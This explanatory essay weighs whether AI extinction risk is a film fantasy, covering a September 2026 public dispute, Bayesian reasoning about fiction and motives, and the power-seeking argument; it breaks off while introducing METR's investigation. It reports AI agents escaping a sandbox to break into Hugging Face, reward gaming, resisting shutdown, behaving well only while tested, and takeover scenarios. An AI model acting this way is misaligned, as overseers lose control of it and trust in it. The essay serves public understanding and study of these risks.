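# Is AI risk a Hollywood fantasy or a real prospect, and how should one act when the odds are unknown?

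## What exactly is in dispute?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do serious harm. Some of that harm, such as fraud and faked images, is already here. The most disputed risk is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Those who fear it mostly have future systems in mind. Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), could do nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as a skilled human. Superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at nearly all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the worry at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Plenty of people have dismissed the worry, and *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists some of the names doubters have given it, including "technopanic" and "Terminator-like fantasies".

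The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and explained why in a thread on X. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what their makers intend), replied within hours that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. On 9 September, the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a 2024 Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, about such a figure. Hinton said 10% seemed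 "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* He thought it very foolish to assume the risk was as low as 1%, and added that nobody really knows how to estimate it sensibly.

Critics answered within days, and several used the word "fantasy". The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complained on 10 September of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported the same day that a Pentagon official had called the warning a doom loop. The science writer Ball (2026) followed on 14 September with *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, and two days later Richard Seymour wrote of an "extinction fantasy" in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026).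 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%, according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. On 1 October Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, professed "zero concerns" about extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Coxon held to his view, telling New York's city council on 5 October that the industry's present course could end in extinction, as Boursorama's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported.

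The two camps agree on more than the headlines suggest. Hubinger wrote in a follow-up post that he thinks the risk from present models is low, and that he worries instead about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Coxon similarly told CNN that today's models might hack into something and damage infrastructure but are not intelligent enough to outsmart humanity, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Marcus grants that superintelligence will presumably come at some point. The dispute is therefore over a forecast about systems that do not yet exist, and people who call the risk a fantasy are rejecting that forecast.

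### Three claims in one word

A person who calls the danger a fantasy may mean any of the following:

- Nobody will build human-level AI soon, if ever. Someone who holds this is a timeline sceptic.
- Human-level AI, if it arrives, is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. Someone who holds this is a danger sceptic.
- Even if there is some chance of catastrophe, nobody need do anything about it now. This is the case for inaction.

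People often hold these claims together, but none of them entails another. Someone could think human-level AI is eighty years off, expect it to be deadly when it comes, and want safety research to begin now because the research may itself take eighty years. That person is sceptical only about the timeline. Their reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and Yampolskiy uses it against people who would delay safety work because they think superintelligence is centuries away. Of the September critics, Marcus comes closest to this position. He disagrees with Coxon about timing but insists that AI carries many real risks. However, he also doubts that a hostile superintelligence would succeed in wiping out humanity, and says he has never seen anyone from the worried camp explain with any sophistication how it would.

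Huang shows that someone can be sceptical about the danger of AI without being sceptical about the timeline. *黄仁勋再谈AI危险论* (杨, 2026) reports that when an interviewer at a conference on 14 September asked him whether AI had already reached human level, he said it had. In the same conversation he said that people make up their extinction odds. He wants engineers to trace each safety incident to its cause and to control it through better technology, procedures and tests. He opposes a slowdown or a large new regulatory regime because he thinks existing law on product liability and cybersecurity already binds AI companies, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*.

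People can also argue for inaction without disputing the risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Yampolskiy quotes, uses the word "deflection" for accepting that the problem is real but arguing against trying to solve it, because it is unsolvable, because other things matter more, or because it is best not to mention it. Yampolskiy's own list of objections includes a more extreme version, "Let the Smarter Beings Win". Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, expects it to replace humanity and sees nothing wrong with that does not dispute Coxon's forecast. Neither does an official who fully believes the warning but thinks a rival country would build superintelligence anyway.

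Almost nobody in the September dispute argued that governments should do nothing about AI. Ball, who dismisses the extinction story, writes that the dangers of AI "require urgent legislation", and he names fraud, child abuse images, copyright breaches and political deepfakes. He complains that talk of extinction draws attention away from them. "Nothing need be done" can therefore mean either that governments should leave AI alone or only that they should not spend effort on extinction. Ball rejects the first claim and leans towards the second.

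Keeping the claims apart matters because evidence against one may leave the others untouched. A leap in what AI systems can do counts against timeline scepticism. It is no answer to Huang, who thinks the leap has happened already. The separation also shows how a figure like Hubinger's could arise from two fairly moderate beliefs. Suppose somebody gives a 50% chance to human-level AI within ten years, and a 20% chance to extinction within that period if it does arrive. Multiplying them gives

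0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1,

or 10%. (Both inputs are invented; they are not Hubinger's.) A timeline sceptic who lowers the first number to 2% and keeps the second gets 0.4%. A danger sceptic who keeps the first and lowers the second to 0.1% gets 0.05%. Both end up with a small number, but what would change the mind of one need not trouble the other.

### How the definition moves the date

Definitions of human-level AI differ over which tasks count and which human is the standard. The usual definition, according to an essay in Prospect, is the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as the average human. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has spoken instead of tasks in which a machine can replace a "median" human. The essay argues that, in practice, proponents leave out empathy and emotional intelligence and keep what they can measure and sell, which makes the concept an arbitrary account of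 human intelligence. This objection has force as a point about psychology but less as a point about danger, since a system with no empathy might still design a virus.

Two researchers may agree on every fact about an AI system while one announces that human-level AI is here and the other puts it decades away, because they define the term differently. Suppose a system writes software and solves mathematical problems better than nearly any human, but cannot run a six-month project without somebody to put it back on course. It meets the standard of the median human on tasks that an examiner can mark, but not that of a skilled professional in every desk job, with whole projects included. Nobody can tell from its exam results when a successor will meet the higher standard. Huang's answer on 14 September was a reply to a loosely worded question, so we can conclude little from his "yes". Superintelligence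 has no agreed test either, and Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* notes that some AI researchers believe it has already arrived and others that it never will.

Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. According to Attack of the Fanboy, Anthropic has told the US government that it expects systems that match or exceed top human experts as early as late 2026 or early 2027. A timeline sceptic who accepted that demanding standard would still reject the date. It makes sense to settle the definition first and then see how much disagreement remains. The definition given at the outset (nearly all intellectual tasks, at the level of a skilled human) is among the more demanding.

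The estimates also cover different outcomes. Hubinger's figure is for AI killing all humans. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than existential catastrophe as a whole. Someone who thinks people would survive under permanent machine rule will give very different numbers for each.

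The deadlines also differ. Huang's 0% covers the period to 2030, while Hubinger's 10% runs to about 2036. The two figures are logically compatible if all of the danger comes after 2030, though probably neither man would welcome that reading.

### Odds, and the lack of them

A few terms from probability theory recur throughout the debate, and a used car can illustrate them. A woman is about to buy a ten-year-old car and wonders whether to pay £600 for a one-year warranty against a breakdown that would cost her £2,000. She learns that 20 in every 100 cars of that make and age break down in this way within a year. Cars of that make and age are her reference class, the set of past cases from which she takes a base rate. The 20% is her prior, her degree of belief before she looks at the particular car. Then a mechanic hears a knock in the engine. Suppose such a knock occurs in 60% of the cars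 that go on to break down and in 15% of those that do not. Out of 100 cars, 12 of the 20 that break down will have the knock, and so will 12 of the 80 that do not. Half of the cars with the knock therefore break down, so her credence, which is her degree of belief expressed as a probability, rises to 50%.

She can use her credence to decide whether to buy the warranty by calculating expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Before the mechanic's visit, her expected loss without the warranty was 0.2 × £2,000 = £400, less than the £600 price. Afterwards it is £1,000, so she should buy the warranty, at least if money is all she cares about. But suppose the car has a full service history and only 10 in 100 such cars break down. The same knock then raises her credence to about 31% and her expected loss to about £615, so the warranty is barely worth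 buying. Changing the reference class has nearly reversed the decision, even though the evidence is the same.

She can at least count cars. The economist Frank Knight built his book *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) on the difference between people who can count past cases and people who cannot. He used "risk" for cases with known odds, whether calculated, as with dice, or taken from records, as with fire insurance. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottle will burst, but he knows roughly what share of them will, and he treats the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases so unlike any others that no such record exists, such as a manufacturer's decision about whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer will form an opinion, perhaps a good one, but he has no set of identical decisions from which to calculate a frequency. Later writers speak of Knightian or deep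 uncertainty when no single set of probabilities can be defended.

Human-level AI looks much more like the enlarged factory than like the champagne. Hinton said the odds are so hard to estimate because humanity has never before made beings that may soon be smarter than itself. Critics draw a harsher conclusion from the same fact. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* likens the exercise to a late-night student bull session and objects that nobody has a framework for assigning such probabilities. Ball thinks that Hubinger's number came out of thin air. They may well be right that 10% is not a measurement. But the objection applies equally to Huang's 0%, which is a far more exact claim. It is also a problem for Hinton, who says that nobody can estimate the chance and yet calls 1% very foolish. His position is consistent only if weak evidence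 can rule out some numbers without picking out one, which is possible but needs an argument.

Knowing the exact probability of an AI catastrophe would not settle what to do. Coxon and Hubinger broadly agree about the danger, but Coxon left Anthropic and says that a temporary ban on improving AI models may be necessary, while Hubinger still works there and believes that the company is trying its best. Ball and Hinton disagree about the danger, yet both want governments to regulate, though against different harms (凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) reported Hinton's renewed call for stronger global rules). *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) criticizes Coxon in its headline for failing to say what anyone is supposed to do. That complaint, fair or not, does not change his estimate of the danger. Choosing a measure also requires knowing what we would give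 up by adopting it, how far it would lower the danger, and how much weight the worst outcome deserves. According to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, Hinton told the *Guardian* in October that he gives a number only to convey that the risk is serious, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. Most people would refuse the ride if they could stay at home, but the same risk might be worth taking for a bleeding passenger in an ambulance.

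## Does it count against the danger that it resembles a film plot?

Many people who call AI extinction a fantasy argue that the fear comes from fiction. They say audiences have watched machines turn on their makers for about a century, so a warning that AI may kill everyone sounds familiar, and listeners mistake familiarity for plausibility. Philip Ball, who makes this case at length in his essay for Prospect, thinks the AI industry has exploited a long history of stories about intelligent machines, and that years of this have "groomed" the public to meet a number like Hubinger's with awe instead of questions. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society whom Ball quotes in his New World article, says such warnings always get huge coverage because they tap into "our very primal fears". The complaint predates the September dispute. In 2023 Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion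 Of AI’s Existential Risk*, called the rise of a murderous superintelligence "a well-known Hollywood plotline" and linked it to the alarm that followed the release of ChatGPT.

A careful critic would argue that people who have seen the *Terminator* films would fear AI even if it were harmless, so their fear is no evidence that AI is dangerous. None of these critics thinks an event is impossible because it has appeared in a film, as pandemics and nuclear wars have.

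Critics also question the motives of people who spread the story. A technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful, so alarm may become what Ball calls "a kind of salesmanship" for the companies that make it. Live Science's opinion piece *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* suggests that AI laboratories may be amplifying fear because it helps them keep investors, defend their valuations and prepare to sell shares to the public.

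### What a film is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the rule behind the used-car sum, can test the argument about films. It is easiest to apply with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. For the knock in the engine, the ratio was 4, which turned 1-to-4 odds of a breakdown into even odds.

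Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. (All the numbers here are invented.) She then considers the dozens of popular films about machines that rebel. If the danger is real, the chance that such films would exist is high, say 95%. If the danger is unreal, the chance is also about 95%, because screenwriters need a menace and James Cameron had no special knowledge of the 2030s when he made *The Terminator* in 1984. The ratio of the two chances is 1, so she stays at 5%. Perhaps a real danger would give the scientists who advise film-makers a little more to talk about. If we therefore lower the second figure to 90%, the ratio becomes 1.06 and her credence rises only to 5.3%.

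The critics' argument has more effect on someone who treats public alarm as evidence. Suppose she starts at 5% and thinks widespread alarm is 60% likely if AI is dangerous but only 20% likely if it is not. The alarm then triples her odds from 1:19 to 3:19, which raises her probability of danger to about 14%. If she then reads Ball and decides that, after a century of robot stories, alarm was 60% likely either way, it is no longer evidence of danger and she returns to 5%.

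She has no reason to go below 5%, because the critics have only removed one reason to believe in the danger. To push her lower, they would need evidence that is more likely if AI is harmless, and some of them offer it. Richards and colleagues argue that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, and that the long road to a fully automated economy would give people many chances to step in. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on whether the danger resembles a film plot.

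Likeness to a film could be a bad sign if claims with exciting plots have a poor record, but showing that they do would require a count. Jules Verne wrote about submarines and space rockets before anyone had built useful ones, and H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in 1914. Plenty of other stories never came true. Someone would have to decide which stories to count before the record could change anyone's credence very much.

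The likeness to a film does justify giving less weight to how widely a claim has spread. A dramatic claim needs less evidence than a dull one to reach a mass audience, so the fact that millions of people have heard Hubinger's 10% figure is poor evidence for it. This doesn't weaken whatever reasons Hubinger has for the figure.

### Errors that stories encourage

Some of the people most worried about AI dislike the film comparison as much as Ball does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained about it in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He wrote that when he tried to discuss advanced AI, people brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time. They didn't believe the films were prophecies, but they treated them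 as historical cases, asking whether building a very smart AI hadn't "led to" nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Yudkowsky caught himself doing the same when he defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel on the grounds that the man had lost most of his hardware.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that a story must commit to specific details, whereas a forecaster can give 30% to one outcome and 20% to another. Together, those details narrow the story to one future among an enormous number. He measures this in bits, where one bit of evidence halves the possibilities and twenty bits pick out one from about a million. Someone who asks whether AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has in his terms jumped to a hundred-bit proposition. That person has skipped nearly all the work, which is finding out which futures deserve attention at all.

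Fiction also favours some kinds of future over others. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, named this "good-story bias". If films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overrate whatever makes a good plot. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with no successor. Such an ending may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes beat the robots, but it would be dull to watch. Correcting for the bias means shifting probability from the robot war to duller hypotheses, and Bostrom thought this might even raise the total probability of existential catastrophe. He was right to say only "possibly", because the correction should also give more weight to the dullest hypothesis, that AI turns out to be useful, expensive and a bit disappointing. Live Science predicts roughly that outcome.

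Detail causes a related mistake, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy. In a study published in 1983, they described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. That answer cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

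Some psychologists have objected that the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. That objection doesn't apply to another experiment in the same paper, because each participant saw only one question and so couldn't read it as a contrast to the other. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters for probabilities about the coming year. One group judged the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. A separate group judged the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break. The geometric mean of the answers was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion with the break. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and the more detailed story seemed over three times as likely.

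An AI scenario with five steps can feel more convincing than the bare claim that AI may kill everyone. But if each step has a 70% chance, given the steps before it, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Writers and readers of vivid scenarios should keep this in mind. Sceptics can also be misled. If there were ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, the total chance would be a little under 10%. Ruling out one route would lower the total only to about 8.6%, although both sides may feel that the sceptic had won the argument. Marcus's demand for a sophisticated account of how AI would kill everyone is hard to satisfy partly because any account specific enough to examine will be improbable. He is still entitled to ask, since a person who can't describe any route has little basis for estimating the total.

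Dismissing a claim because it sounds like fiction repeats the error Yudkowsky complained of, because it still treats a film as evidence, though now as evidence of safety. He suggested that one of the best ways to skew the debate would be to make the worried side start by refuting *The Terminator*. Experience can also mislead people into feeling safe. Yudkowsky (2008) points out that people who have lived only with small floods tend to treat them as the upper limit and build on the flood plain. Humanity has never been through an extinction, so it may underrate the chance of one. This explains how people could be too calm about AI, but doesn't establish that they are.

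### Do films really make people afraid?

So far we have granted that films cause the fear. The military technology expert Paul Scharre, quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), wondered whether anyone would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter had tested much the same question in a survey experiment on "killer robots", published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018.

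Young and Carpenter describe their survey experiment in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of hit films and series they had seen, several of them about killer robots. Half answered the film questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they had robot films fresh in mind, and half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed the answers. Neither the label nor being reminded of the films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had found earlier that support for a ban did not change when she used the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" instead of a neutral description.

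The exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction. They were more hostile to autonomous weapons than other respondents, and even more hostile if they had answered the film questions first. The effect appeared only among the most devoted viewers. When respondents explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

This is decent evidence against the idea that a scary word or a passing reminder of a film frightens the public. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a lifetime of films, because Young and Carpenter had no comparison group of Americans who grew up without them. They also didn't randomly assign people to watch science fiction for years, so the devoted viewers may have differed from others in other ways. The survey was also about weapons, which people can oppose without worrying about extinction. Young and Carpenter conclude that "legitimate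 fears" drive public opposition more than scaremongering does. Their data support the point about scaremongering, but an opinion survey can't show that a fear is legitimate.

Films can also make people like robots. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 young adults to watch either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief who befriends his service robot, or a comedy about a would-be time traveller. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea afterwards of what a humanlike robot is. That clearer idea was associated with a stronger sense of connection to such robots, which was in turn associated with more willingness to buy or use one. The pattern lasted at least two weeks, but the sample is very small and the effect indirect. Larger surveys point the same way, though they cannot establish a cause. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) found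 in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* that Americans who watched more science fiction tended to be more favourable to AI. Calvert Jones and Celia Paris, however, ran three experiments on dystopian fiction, summarised in Alliance for Peacebuilding's *How does fiction shape politics*, and in all three it made people readier to justify radical and even violent political action. Stories can therefore shift attitudes, but they do not reliably make people more afraid of AI.

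In a newer study, *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, in one wave before chatbots became common and another after. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and separately asked what the student expected to happen. The bad futures were vivid and detailed, and about a third of the students simply named a well-known work and assumed the interviewer would understand ("Like the Matrix!"). The good futures contained little beyond better healthcare. Yet the students seldom treated films as forecasts, and tended to say that milder versions of the problems might be real. Sixty interviews cannot measure an effect, but they fit Yudkowsky's suspicion that people use films as a stock of examples without believing them.

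These studies all concern the general public, but the September warnings came from AI researchers. Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), a hostile survey of AI speculation, argues that science fiction has inspired several generations of scientists and engineers and has sometimes narrowed their thinking. If so, the researchers may be more like the devoted viewers in Young and Carpenter's sample than like the average American. The claim that fiction causes the fear could then be stronger for experts than for the public, about whom critics usually make it, but none of these studies tested this.

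### The worry before Hollywood

The story of the murderous creation is older than cinema. Ball's Prospect essay traces it from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) through Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which contains a "Book of the Machines", to the Czech writer Karel Čapek. In Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", a company mass-produces artificial workers, who rebel and wipe out humanity.

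Scientists took up the idea after they had built the first computers. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, and cited *Erewhon* for how it might happen. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), wrote in the journal *Science* in 1960 that people who give a task to a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. He illustrated this with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom goes on fetching water until the boy nearly drowns. But he also had evidence from a real computer program, which had recently learned to beat its own programmer at draughts, so a machine's makers could no longer assume that they would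 foresee its moves.

In 1965 Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good made the argument that Hubinger still relies on. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual activities would be better than humans at designing machines, including its own successors, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good said such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. Good was later one of Stanley Kubrick's advisers on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film with a homicidal computer.

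These dates show that *The Terminator* cannot have given Turing the idea in 1951, but he and Good both acknowledged the influence of older fiction. Novelists and scientists took ideas from each other throughout. That matters less than it may seem, because a person can take an idea from a novel and then find a good argument for it, and the argument has to be judged separately from the idea's origin. Leo Szilard had read Wells's novel about atomic bombs before he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and his physics was sound.

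An early date doesn't make the worry correct, either. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Grba adds that the mathematician John von Neumann considered runaway AI in the 1940s and rejected the idea. The early date does show that capable people set out the reasoning decades before anyone was selling chatbots.

### Who gains from the warning?

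That history also shows that AI companies did not invent the danger to advertise their products. The founders of OpenAI, for example, gave the danger as one of their reasons for starting it in 2015. The companies may still find the story convenient now, but Ball himself believes that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith and that many of those who make such claims mean them. In Prospect he suggests that the technology companies promoted a myth of their own genius so successfully that they came to believe it. Even so, a commercial motive can distort a sincere person's judgment.

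Companies have several reasons to exaggerate. Talk of enormous power may attract investors. Strict rules may favour a large company that can afford to comply more easily than its smaller rivals can. Warnings about a future danger, in 2035 for example, need not deter customers from subscribing today. Ball notices that casting the machine as the villain may also make readers forget to ask about the engineers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a supposedly sealed environment and broke into the data platform Hugging Face, and the press widely reported that the AI had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, gives a less cinematic account, in which OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and its engineers had inadvertently left the system a route to the internet. Her account is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible,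 but it is less reassuring about the risk, because careless engineers could let a dangerous system get loose.

The same companies have reasons to play the danger down. Warnings can bring regulators and lawsuits, and frighten customers and staff. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades denying that their products were harmful, and few industries have tried to attract buyers by saying their product might kill everyone. Huang, who puts the risk at 0%, sells the chips AI runs on and would lose money in a slowdown. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who wrote *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* with three others, is a vice president at Google. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's fears because of its interests should discount these reassurances too.

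A company's warning is some evidence of danger, but much weaker evidence than an informed outsider's, because warnings help the company whether or not the danger is real. Bayes' rule accounts for this through the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the warning if the danger is real divided by its probability if it is not. To use invented figures again, suppose a company would issue a warning with 50% probability if the danger were real and 40% if it were not. The ratio is 1.25, which raises a credence of 5% to only about 6%. If those probabilities were 50% and 10% for an informed outsider, the ratio would be 5, and the credence would rise to about 21%.

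Outsiders have also given such warnings. Turing, Wiener and Good had no AI company to promote. Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford when he listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among the ways humanity might end, twenty years before ChatGPT. Stuart Russell is a university professor. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Coxon has left Anthropic. Few of them are entirely disinterested, because books, reputations and research grants also depend on the subject, and Grba points out that technology money has helped to build the academic study of existential risk. Ball complains that cognitive scientists despair of Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness. This concerns Hinton's judgment rather than his honesty, but it would also lower the ratio for his warning. We also can't multiply the ratios for all these people as though each had reached his view alone. Many of them have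 read the same few books and one another's work, so ten warnings may count for little more than two or three.

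## Is there a case for danger that does not rest on fiction?

How much the warnings should count depends on the argument behind them. Nick Bostrom gave the core of it in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, and Stuart Russell restated it for general readers in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set it out as a chain of premises in a report that he first circulated in 2021, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The argument makes four claims:

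- An AI system may pursue a goal that differs from what its makers wanted.
- Whatever the goal is, the system will usually do better at it with more resources, and if nobody switches it off.
- A capable enough system could get its way even if people resisted.
- People will have reasons to deploy such a system anyway.

### A goal nobody intended

Developers rarely write down everything they want from an AI system. They reward it during training for something they can measure, and it learns whatever behaviour earns the reward. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing video game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. They wanted it to finish the race. Instead the program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept crashing and catching fire, but scored about 20% more than human players.

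A program can also learn the wrong goal when its reward is correct. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained a program to run through a video-game level and collect a coin that always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin during training.

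A very intelligent system would probably work out what its makers had meant, but Bostrom points out that knowing what people want is different from wanting it too. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and argues that almost any amount of it could go with almost any final goal, even calculating the digits of pi for ever. This claim is only about what is possible, so it doesn't show that the systems companies build will have strange goals. Today's chatbots are usually quite good at grasping what a request means.

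### Resources and the off switch

Russell's best-known example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off on the way, so a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival. Bostrom calls aims of this sort instrumental because they matter only as steps towards something else. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, reasoning better, and acquiring technology and resources. Since these help with nearly any final goal, he expects very different systems to pursue them, an idea he calls instrumental convergence.

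A designer can weaken the incentive. Suppose a robot has a plan that it thinks is 90% likely to be worth £10 to its owner and 10% likely to cost her £20. (The figures are invented, but the reasoning is Russell's.) If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is

0.9 × £10 − 0.1 × £20 = £7.

If the robot lets her inspect the plan and switch it off when the plan is bad, she avoids the loss, and the expected value rises to 0.9 × £10 = £9. The robot does £2 better by leaving the switch alone, entirely because it is unsure what she wants. A robot that is certain its plan is good expects £10 either way, and if she sometimes stops good plans by mistake, it does better to disable the switch. Russell therefore wants developers to build machines that remain uncertain about human preferences. Nobody has yet shown how to guarantee this in systems as capable as the ones he worries about.

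### Enough ability, and a reason to use it

A machine with an incentive to resist its owner is dangerous only if it is also highly capable. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which follows Carlsmith closely, says the system would have to outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and military or political strategy. It might also be able to tell whether it was in training or in use, and could then behave well while its makers were testing it. Carlsmith puts less weight than earlier writers on I. J. Good's intelligence explosion or on a single machine dominating the world. In his account, many systems acting in many places could together take control away from people.

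Carlsmith worries more about systems that look good enough to use than about obviously dangerous ones, which their makers might never release. A system that looks good enough could be enormously profitable, and a company that held it back might lose to a rival that released its own. A fault that appears only in unusual situations could also survive a lot of testing.

In 2021 Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, on the assumption that all the premises above it were true. His forecast ran to 2070.

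| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% |
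| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his total to above 10%. If someone is certain that such systems will become possible, the 65% becomes 100% and the product rises only to about 8%, so most of Carlsmith's doubt was about the danger rather than the date. Someone sceptical of the danger might change both of the 40% figures to 5%, which would bring the product below 0.1%. Two people can therefore accept the same chain of reasoning and reach estimates more than fiftyfold apart, because they disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people could stop AI that had gone wrong.

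Unlike most films, the argument doesn't assume that the machine is malicious or conscious. Russell writes that plots about machines that wake up and hate us miss the point, because "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters". A chess program, for example, takes your queen without disliking you. "Goal" and "seeking" here mean only that when something blocks the system's way to an outcome, it tends to find another way. The argument may still be wrong, but pointing out that software has no feelings is not enough to refute it.

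### What AI agents did in July 2026

Until recently, the evidence that AI systems would seek power was mostly theoretical. In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found no public example of a system seeking power against its makers' wishes. Two incidents in July 2026 came closer to being examples.

The larger incident was the attack on Hugging Face, which Melanie Mitchell attributed to missing safeguards and careless engineers. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written. An agent here is an AI program that works through a task over many steps without supervision.

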